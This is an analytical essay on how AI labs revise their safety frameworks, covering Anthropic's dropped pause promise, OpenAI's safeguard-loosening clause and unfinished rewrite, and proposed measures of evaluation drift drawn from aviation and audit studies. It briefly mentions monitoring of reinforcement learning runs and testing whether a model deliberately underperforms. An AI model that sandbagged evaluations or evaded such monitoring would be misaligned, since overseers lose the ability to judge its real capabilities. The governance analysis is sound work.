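A lab's policy can also state in advance when its requirements may be loosened. When METR first promoted these policies in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, it suggested that labs leave themselves a way to continue if less careful rivals rushed ahead. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Version 2.0 broadened the exception, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

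OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
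- It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it can release a model with High capability once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" labels because they played no operational part in its work. Experts were split over the new framework, according to Fortune.

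The public acknowledgement is the most useful of the three conditions because outsiders can tell whether OpenAI has met it. The comparison with the other developer is weaker than it looks, because if every lab adopted this clause, the least careful one would set the minimum standard and the rest would only have to stay somewhat above it. A similar shifting comparison misled NASA's engineers over the shuttle's seals. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

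OpenAI wrote the clause before it had a model that needed it. It did not rely on the clause for Astra, its first model at the Critical level, saying Astra's own safeguards were sufficient.

### The end of the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language.

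Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, but had weakened its promises about future ones. For example, Anthropic had required security strong enough to protect the weights of more capable models from state-level attackers. That requirement became an industry-wide recommendation, which Anthropic will "strive to advance" but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to write an "affirmative case", an argument that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, for any model that could do an entry-level researcher's job.

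Anthropic also now begins with weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones.

In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. The reports can also cover models that only its staff use. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments.

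Later versions have not restored the promise. Version 3.1, from April 2026, stated more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but did not require it to. Version 3.2, from the same month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4, from July, still separates the recommendations for the industry from Anthropic's own plans.

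### Karnofsky's argument for softer consequences

Karnofsky had pushed for this rewrite since February 2025. He gave several reasons for it, and the one that bears most directly on evaluations runs roughly as follows:

1. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, its highest thresholds for weapons and automated research, the old policy would have required it to protect the weights from state-backed attackers.
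2. No lab could achieve that soon without pausing or slowing drastically, perhaps for years. Yet Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years.
3. Pausing alone would badly damage the company and bring little public benefit, because competitors would carry on.
4. Staff therefore felt strong pressure to find that models lacked these capabilities and that safeguards were on track.
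5. If such a finding no longer forces the company to pause, staff can more easily describe the risk as they see it.

To support the third step, Karnofsky argues that a lab may spend a long time in what he calls a grey zone, where it can neither show that a model's risk is low nor persuade anyone that it is high. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a company that paused at such a moment to look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

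Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic's decisions were unreasonable, so the argument is a reason to prevent distortion, not evidence that any past result was wrong. The public record loosely fits the argument. When ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic was willing to say that Opus 4 might need them. At CBRN-4, where no adequate safeguards were expected soon, it relaxed the cutoff in its virology trial, though this did not change the result for Opus 4.6.

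The fifth step is the weakest. A finding of high risk could still alarm customers, investors and regulators, and the chief executive would still have a launch date in mind. Version 3.0 removed only the consequence that Anthropic had imposed on itself. At the top thresholds, that was probably the most serious consequence, since a pause could last years, so the change should help somewhat there. It should matter much less to a team choosing how many attempts to run in an ordinary evaluation.

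The argument is also limited to consequences for missing goals that a company can't meet. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. Researchers prioritised those defences largely because the policy required them, and busy people in many departments had to cooperate to make them work. He concludes that a goal works best when it is demanding but within reach, just as a runner does better trying for a personal record than for a world record. Anthropic could have followed that advice and still promised to delay a release if it missed a reachable goal. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are incentive enough, though he admits that this is an open question.

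Another remedy for biased judgement is outside review. A reviewer with no stake in the launch would feel little of the pressure in the fourth step, even if the consequences stayed severe. Karnofsky supports outside review and said that Anthropic was trying to start it soon, but version 3.0 requires it only at a very high level of capability. He explained that a reviewer who got things wrong could do a lot of damage, and that independent reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and may donate to AI safety organizations. These are fair reasons to go slowly, but for now Anthropic still judges its own models.

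Candour about a risk also has to prompt some response. Williams and Freund expect that a pause would attract far more attention than a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway. Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, but they still came to prefer it because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave a promise in place that it won't follow. They had already thought a pause was unlikely.

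### People who relied on the promise

Many critics agreed that the old promise had to go, but their complaint was about the people who had believed it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in reply to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. He said he had told some of them that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it, and that they broadly dismissed this.

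In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an old exchange that Habryka had kept. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalled that employees had told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When that assurance lapsed, they pointed to the scaling policy. Habryka argued that the promise benefited Anthropic by making it more acceptable to work there.

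In Anthropic's defense, Karnofsky noted that the policy had always allowed for revision and contained an escape clause, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression. He also denied that the company could revise its policy whenever it liked, pointing out that this rewrite had taken a year of work. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by now. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger maintained that he had said only where the lines were, not that they would never move.

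Hubinger's defence is hard to accept in full. An if-then promise reassures people because they expect it to still hold when the "if" comes true. If the company may withdraw it beforehand, knowing the exact threshold doesn't help much. Bowman's reply is better, since a company can make a promise sincerely and the conditions it counted on may never arrive. But his reply would have been more convincing if Anthropic had stated those conditions prominently in 2023.

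The timing counts in Anthropic's favour. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had broken its promises but gave it credit for saying so in advance, instead of quietly changing the policy just before a release. People who had relied on the promised pause could reconsider before Anthropic declared any model dangerous enough to trigger it. But outsiders now have reason to discount Anthropic's next promise.

### A separate document for the law

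Gallagher complains that California's SB 53 binds Anthropic to a vague document and leaves its more detailed policy voluntary. Shortly before the law took effect, Gallagher reports, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic had designed it to be easy to comply with.

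OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The new document mainly covers released models and covers internal ones only in some cases, so a promise to halt development may fall outside it.

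There is a reasonable case for two documents. If every voluntary promise became legally enforceable, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less, and the public would lose the more ambitious version. Gallagher quotes a counterview from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who says SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to set good standards in law. Gallagher accepts that lawmakers shouldn't write the technical rules but doesn't want the companies to write them either. She points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

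Keeping the voluntary document separate from the legally required one does make revision easier. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it edited the voluntary document and didn't have to weaken the other.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But when it announced on August 18, 2026 that it would revise the framework, it already suspected that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later under the existing framework, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

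Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the changes as part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. Many of the measures it had already taken were stricter. OpenAI's expanded monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored. When the system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

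Here practice had become stricter than the written standard, so changing the text to match would be an improvement. Until OpenAI does so, managers who decided that 20% was too much could halve the monitoring without amending or violating the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to public release, but a company can revise a description of its practice more easily than a commitment.

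The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified certain safeguards. On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused, and it could argue that it had specified those safeguards by then. In a September policy statement, OpenAI said it would "slow or stop" unsafe development as its framework requires, but that wording is looser than the framework's "halt." A rewrite could add the stricter monitoring while softening the halt requirement, and a reader who saw only the additions would think the whole document had become stricter.

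### Five questions about a revision

Five signs help distinguish an honest revision from one that only makes drift official. A lab that changes a rule before seeing a model's results can't be fitting the rule to that model. A change made for convenience is less likely if the people who approve it aren't responsible for the launch date. If the lab discloses its old practice, outsiders can see whether it was meeting the old rule. A lab that has really learned something will probably tighten some rules as well as loosen others. A loosened rule is less suspicious if the release already under way still has to meet the old one.

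The table applies these questions to two of Anthropic's changes.

| Question | Insider amendment, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it come before the results? | Probably not, with the launch about a week away | Partly: work began a year earlier, but the next model was ready for internal use that day |
| Who approved it? | The board, under the policy's own procedure | The board, under the same procedure |
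| Did Anthropic disclose the old practice? | It published the new wording but not how well it had met the old | Largely, with Karnofsky's account of the pressure on staff |
| Did it tighten anything? | No | Yes, including risk reports that can cover internal models |
| Did the looser rule apply to the release under way? | Yes | Yes, for at least one requirement |

The May amendment does badly. An innocent explanation is that staff were about to apply ASL-3 for the first time and had to decide what the footnote meant. Even so, Anthropic could have kept the old text for Opus 4 and published a recorded deviation explaining which insiders it could not yet defend against. It could then have told outsiders about the gap without having to delay the launch.

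Version 3.0 does better, although it loosened far more. For the next model, Mythos Preview, it removed the requirement to make an affirmative case for a model that can replace an entry-level researcher. Several employees thought Mythos Preview might be close to that level. Anthropic published an analysis of the model's risks anyway, so the change probably had little effect on that release. The promise to pause was a much bigger loss, but Anthropic had not found that any model had triggered it.

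The smaller change therefore looks more like drift, while the larger one looks like an open decision to promise less. Answering the questions shows how a lab changed a rule, but not whether the new rule is safe enough. A company could also pass most of them by loosening its rules early and a little at a time.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended its testing interval, dropped the promise about ASL-4 and broadened its escape clause. It narrowed the security standard in May 2025 and gave up the promise to pause nine months later. Other changes strengthened the policy, such as a new weapons threshold in March 2025 and the trust's new powers in 2026. Each marked-up copy compares a version only with the one before it, so someone judging the next revision should also read it against the policy of September 2023.

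## Which signs show that practice has left the protocol

Comparing versions of a policy can show how a lab's promises have changed, but finding out what its staff did requires examining records of their work. Investigators of a 2014 plane crash had unusually good records of this kind.

### A check that two pilots had stopped doing

On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway in Bedford, Massachusetts, during takeoff and burned. All seven people aboard died. The pilots had forgotten to release the gust lock, which holds a parked plane's control surfaces still so that wind can't damage them. They had also skipped the flight control check, in which pilots move each control as far as it will go in both directions. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM* that this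 check would have alerted them to the lock.

The NTSB searched one of the jet's recorders for movements of the controls. It held data from the jet's last 176 takeoffs, over nine months, all flown by the same two pilots. Before the 175 takeoffs that preceded the crash, the pilots had completed the control check twice and done part of it 16 times. Before the other 157, or about 90%, they had not fully checked even one control. The NTSB put the share of takeoffs without a complete check at 98%.

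The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the pilots' control checks by takeoff. Eight of the 18 checks, including the only two complete ones, came in the first 14 recorded takeoffs. The pilots did checks before only 4 of the next 36 takeoffs and 6 of the 125 after that. Anyone who had looked at the data after 50 takeoffs could have seen the decline, 126 takeoffs before the crash.

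Nobody looked at the flight data, because the company had no program for monitoring it. On paper, the company seemed well run. It had passed voluntary safety audits in 2010 and 2012, although the 2012 auditor watched no flights because the company had none planned. A speaker at an NTSB meeting called its manual "remarkably well written", according to AIN's *NTSB Faults Pilot Compliance, Gust Lock in GIV Crash* (2015). The manual required pilots to complete every checklist. The chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure they did, was one of the two pilots on the flight that crashed.

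Both pilots died, and neither the data nor other evidence told the NTSB much about why they had stopped, though it thought procedural drift had probably played a part. Two pilots who fly almost exclusively with each other may drop a check together. Pilots at a large airline have more reason to do things the standard way because they keep flying with new colleagues. A small evaluation team that has worked together for years is more like the crew of the business jet.

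### Nearly 144,000 other flights

The NTSB didn't know how many other crews skipped the check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews did not comply with the manufacturers' requirements on 17.66% of flights, doing only part of the check before 15.62% and none of it before 2.03%.

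Incomplete checks were common across the study, which partly supported the NTSB's suggestion that the Bedford pilots might not be unusual. But those pilots had skipped the whole check on about 90% of takeoffs, compared with 2% across the study. An average for an industry or a lab can look acceptable even when one team almost never performs a step.

The true rate may have been higher than the study found, because its data came from operators that monitored their flights, and only about 1% of business operators did. But some of the partial checks may have been minor lapses, such as a pilot moving one control most of the way instead of all the way.

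Compliance changed little after news of the accident. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.80% before the crash and 1.47% after it, but had risen to 2.03% by the end of 2015. The overall rate of noncompliance was 17.66% before the NTSB released its final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after.

### Nine signs for AI evaluations

The closest thing an AI lab has to the jet's recorder is the log from its evaluation software, which can record which model ran, when, with what settings and how many times. The table lists nine signs of drift that someone could calculate from such logs, other internal records or published documents.

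All nine signs are proposals that nobody has validated on AI labs. A study could validate them by showing, for example, that labs with worse numbers later turn out to have missed dangerous capabilities more often. Until then, a bad number is only a reason to investigate, and it may have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Formula | Data source | Innocent explanation | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
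| Tests on the released model | Required tests run on the released weights ÷ tests the protocol requires on those weights | Evaluation logs | The last stage of training changed very little | Staff and auditors; outsiders if the system card names the checkpoint for each test |
| Time for final tests | Launch date − date of the final checkpoint | Training logs and release date | Most of the tests are automated | Staff and auditors; outsiders usually see only the launch date |
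| Substituted steps | Steps replaced by something else ÷ prescribed steps | Protocol and evaluation logs | The replacement is a better test | Staff and auditors; outsiders in part, by comparing system cards |
| Unrecorded deviations | Steps changed or omitted without a recorded approval ÷ prescribed steps | Evaluation logs, compared with the list of approved deviations | Someone approved the change but forgot to file it | Staff and auditors |
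| Lost numbers | Numerical thresholds replaced by judgement ÷ numerical thresholds in the previous version | Successive frameworks and protocols | The old number measured the wrong thing | Anyone, if the lab publishes the thresholds |
| Edits before launch | Framework edits in the 30 days before a launch ÷ all edits that year | Dated versions of the framework | The lab launches models often | Anyone, if the lab keeps old versions online |
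| Repeated waivers | Number of releases in a row for which the lab waived the same requirement | List of approved deviations | The requirement is obsolete | Staff, auditors and perhaps the board |
| Corrections after launch | Published results later corrected ÷ all published results | Change logs of system cards | The lab checks its work unusually well | Anyone, if the lab marks its corrections |
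| Late system card | Publication date of the card − launch date | The lab's website | The first release was a limited preview | Anyone |

### What the logs can show

A lab can check whether staff tested the released model by comparing the hash of the weights file they tested with the hash of the released one. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. If the evaluation software saves the hash with every run, this check takes minutes.

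A difference between the tested and released weights may mean little, because labs sometimes release a compressed copy of a model that is cheaper to run and behaves almost identically. The same weights can also behave differently with new instructions or filters around them, so the log needs to record those too. The formula counts only tests that the protocol requires on the released weights. Otherwise, a lab would be penalized for running its biology tests on a version that doesn't refuse requests, even if its policy called for one.

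The number of days between the final checkpoint and the launch is most useful when compared with the time the protocol needs. If the tests on the final model take ten days when staff run them one after another, and the lab launches after four, staff must have run some tests in parallel, shortened them, skipped them or used an older checkpoint, and the logs should show which.

The share of substituted steps doesn't measure how good the substitutes were. Anthropic's new autonomy tasks, which were probably an improvement, would count the same as a survey that replaced automated tests.

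To count unrecorded deviations, an auditor lists every departure from the protocol that appears in the logs, then checks the approval records for an approval dated before the step. Any departure without one is unrecorded. Some steps leave little trace in the logs. For example, a log can show that someone opened a transcript, but not that they read it. For these steps, an auditor has to talk to people or repeat a sample of the work.

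A single waiver may be sensible, but a lab that waives the same requirement for four releases in a row has in effect changed its rule without admitting it. Waivers should therefore be counted separately for each requirement. Four waivers of four different requirements suggest a different problem, perhaps a rushed release or an overly demanding protocol.

### What outsiders can count

Outsiders can compare versions of a lab's published framework and look for numbers that have disappeared. Stelling and colleagues found two cases. In one, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates", with no number. Doubling was only an example, so the change is smaller than it might seem, but outsiders now can't tell what rate would count.

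The other example is xAI, whose draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it removed the thresholds from the final version. A draft isn't binding, and xAI may have decided that the numbers were badly chosen, but the change removed limits that one of its models had just exceeded. The final version still contained the 50% limit on dishonesty, so anyone who only checked whether the framework had numerical limits would have missed the change.

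Qualitative thresholds remain common. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine AI companies, found that their frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative ones. Quantitative thresholds would help only if the tests still work. Once models reach the top of a test's range, as happened with Anthropic's automated research tasks, a precise limit on that test can be less informative than a careful judgement.

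Some edits will come shortly before a launch by chance, so timing alone doesn't show that launch pressure caused them. If a lab launches five models a year and the 30-day periods before the launches don't overlap, those periods cover 150 days, or 41% of the year. About that share of edits would fall just before a launch even if nobody had considered the launch dates. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and released several models in the same months, so some of its edits were very likely to come shortly before a release. An edit's timing matters less than whether it loosens a requirement that the next model would otherwise have had to meet.

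Corrections after launch are probably the hardest sign to interpret, because a lab that never rechecks its results won't find mistakes to correct. The direction of the mistakes may be more informative than their number. If mistakes were equally likely to make a model look safer or more dangerous, there would be about a 1% chance that at least nine of ten made it look safer. A lab with that record should look for a cause. The cause need not be launch pressure, since a broken tool tends to lower a model's score on a dangerous task, which makes the model look safer. But if staff investigate surprisingly high scores and accept surprisingly low ones, more of the mistakes that make the model look safer will reach publication.

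### Late and missing system cards

The delay in publishing a system card is the easiest sign to measure, and there were several examples in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a card, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). In 2023 it had pledged at the White House to publish reports, including safety evaluation results, on major new models. Google said on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that its model card was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't published the card. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes the eventual card as "significantly delayed" and says the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers.

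Other labs besides Google also reported late or incompletely. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research system weeks after the release. Meta issued no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and critics found its safety report short and lacking in detail. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although, according to Stelling and colleagues, its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. That framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out.

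A company may have run the tests even if it hasn't published a model card, and Google said it had run them. But until a card appears, outsiders have only the company's word for it. Even with a detailed card, readers can't tell whether staff ran some of the tests after the launch unless the card dates each one.

The main releases of 2026 have generally come with a report at or near launch. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day it released the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation, independent external testing and whether the model might deliberately underperform. These reports are a clear improvement on a card that was still "forthcoming" after the launch.

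The delay between a launch and its safety post depends on what counts as the launch, and in 2026 that is hard to settle. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Its safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), is from October 13. That is a delay of 13 days from the announcement to partners, but the delay from general release would be shorter and perhaps zero. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to partners raised the same problem. A lab could avoid the argument by giving the dates of the partner announcement, general release and first internal use.

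It can also be unclear which model a report covers. For the Deep Think update, Google pointed to an older model's evaluations, so someone who checked only whether a model card existed would have found nothing wrong.

None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index measures how late a company publishes its system cards. Late or missing documents are easier to count when a law specifies what companies must publish. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research group in Ireland, counts the missing summaries of training data that the European Union requires from AI companies. The group still had to decide whether closely related models needed separate summaries.

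### Forty steps

Suppose a lab's protocol for one release has 40 steps. Staff do 31 as written, change 5 with approval, change 3 without approval and omit 1 without recording it. The main figures are:

Adherence = 31 / 40 = 77.5%

Unrecorded deviation = (3 + 1) / 40 = 10%

Recorded share of deviations = 5 / 9 ≈ 56%

The lab could easily overstate its adherence by mistake. If managers rely on the list of approved deviations, they will see five changes, assume that staff did the other 35 steps as written, and report 87.5% adherence with every deviation approved. Only a comparison with the logs would reveal the four deviations missing from the list.

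Adherence also treats approved and unapproved changes alike. If a second lab does 36 of its 40 steps as written and drops the other four without recording it, its adherence is 90%, well above the first lab's, even though nobody has considered whether the omissions are safe. The unrecorded share is 10% at both labs, and it is a better guide to how much their managers don't know.

Now suppose that the first lab's figures are the latest of three releases:

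| Release | As written | Changed with approval | Changed or omitted without approval | Adherence | Unrecorded deviation | Deviations recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 4 | 1 | 87.5% | 2.5% | 4 of 5 |
| Second | 33 | 5 | 2 | 82.5% | 5% | 5 of 7 |
| Third | 31 | 5 | 4 | 77.5% | 10% | 5 of 9 |

Adherence fell by ten percentage points, which might only mean that the protocol is becoming outdated. The unrecorded share quadrupled, which is more worrying. Staff made four more deviations in the third release than in the first, and only one of those four had approval. If the releases had come in the opposite order, adherence would have risen from 77.5%, and the lab would have been improving.

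These numbers are small, however. If nothing had changed and five unrecorded deviations were split at random between the first and third releases, at least four would land in the third about 19% of the time. A manager needs more releases to draw firm conclusions from the trend, but can read the four deviations now. Their content may matter more than their number, since skipping the retest of the final model and skipping a routine form count equally, at 2.5% each.

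### When the numbers look too good

Once a lab publishes figures like these, it has a reason to improve the figures without improving the work. It could add 20 trivial steps that staff always complete, which would raise its adherence from 77.5% to 85% (51 of 60). It could approve the four unrecorded deviations after the release and claim that all nine are on record. It could publish a thin system card on launch day and reduce the delay to zero. The lab can easily block some of these tricks by finalizing the list of steps before testing begins and counting only approvals that came before the step.

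Scores based on published promises have a similar weakness. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. On 16 of their 65 criteria, a company outside the five they consider the leading developers scored highest. Those companies may have better ideas, but they may also promise more easily because they are under less pressure to deliver.

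Targets can also discourage honesty inside a lab. If managers criticise teams for recording many deviations, the simplest response is to stop recording them. A manager who saw only the recorded count would then think the team had become more disciplined, when more deviations were going unrecorded. The lab should treat a large number of recorded deviations mainly as a reason to review the protocol.

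Perfect adherence can also be a warning sign. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights. Crews intentionally deviated from procedure at least once on 49% of them. Many of these deviations may have been trivial, but airline procedures are mature and pilots practise them constantly, so an evaluation team with a new protocol and a new kind of model is unlikely to do better.

A lab that reports five releases in a row with no deviations from its protocol may be failing to notice them. If staff do each of 40 steps as written 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of a release with no deviations is 0.98^40, or about 45%, and the chance of five in a row is about 2%. The lab might be far more reliable than this if software runs nearly all the steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance of five in a row is about 82%.

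To tell which explanation is right, an outsider could ask how many of the steps people did by hand, and how the lab would have found out if someone had skipped one. The company that operated the Bedford jet had no way to detect skipped steps.

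## What audits have found and missed in other organizations

The company that operated the Bedford jet had passed two voluntary safety audits, so a clean audit doesn't guarantee that people follow procedures. But audits differ in who pays for them, whether anyone checks the auditors and what happens after a bad result. Researchers have tested a few of these features carefully, while others are well regarded despite little evidence that they work.

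### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports the readings to the plant and the state regulator.

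*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a pollution audit system that was strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an auditing firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report. In practice, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that its own reviews of them had become a formality.

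Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
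- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Toward the end of the study, the researchers also sent the colleges to back-check a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. A reading in that band is easy to invent and unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

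The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules. So the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was small.

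The experiment did not end false reporting. At plants under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The estimated effect on pollution also depends partly on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect by a third to a half, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine. Over a period longer than the experiment's two years, the people doing the back-checks might also start to collude with the auditors.

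A bigger limitation for anyone copying the design is that the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Tying pay to accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at plants under those rules, perhaps because they had learned that such checks were possible there. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can simply keep the extra money.

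A 20% rate of back-checks sounds low, but it works well against habits. Suppose that the checks are random and always expose an invented reading. An auditor who invents one reading then has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, while for an auditor who invents ten the chance is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Random back-checks are therefore better suited to finding drift than a single shortcut in the week before a launch.

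### Being watched

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without warning. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used these inspections as a natural experiment. It compared about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. The patients were on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, and were admitted to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

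Of the patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22). If the inspections caused the difference, they prevented about 290 deaths among patients admitted in those weeks, with a plausible range of about 25 to 540. To test whether chance could explain the drop, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. The drop was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%.

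Hospitals couldn't choose the week of the audit, so there is little reason to expect that their patients were healthier then. AcademyHealth, a health research organization, pointed out that this makes a causal explanation more likely than in most observational studies but doesn't prove it. The main weakness is that nobody knows what the staff did differently. Infections, deaths after cardiac arrest and standard measures of patient safety did not change significantly, though extra care should have improved at least some of them. The Rheumatologist mentions one possible explanation, that staff might check prescriptions more carefully before patients go home.

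Death rates returned to their earlier level after the inspectors left. Apparently the staff could do slightly better than usual but didn't keep it up, possibly because the extra attention took time from other work. A review of hospital audits, summarized in *Do audits work to improve hospital care*, similarly concluded that audits imposed from outside raise awareness but have no lasting impact. Change was more likely to last when staff had started the audit themselves.

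The evidence on accreditation as a whole is broader but weaker. The systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a positive effect, five reported none, and no study found that accreditation did harm overall. However, several of them compared hospitals that complied well with the standards to hospitals that complied badly. A well-run hospital will probably have better paperwork and fewer deaths, whether or not one causes the other. The favorable comparisons of death rates also came from only two programs, the Joint Commission's and one in Denmark.

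If people behave better when they are inspected, inspectors looking for drift will see less of it than usual. Airlines try to get around this with line operations safety audits, which researchers at the University of Texas developed with airlines in the 1990s. A trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records what difficulties arise, what mistakes the crew make and how they deal with them. The observer leaves out the pilots' names, and the airline promises not to punish anyone based on the notes. The aim is to learn how crews normally fly, including which checks they skip.

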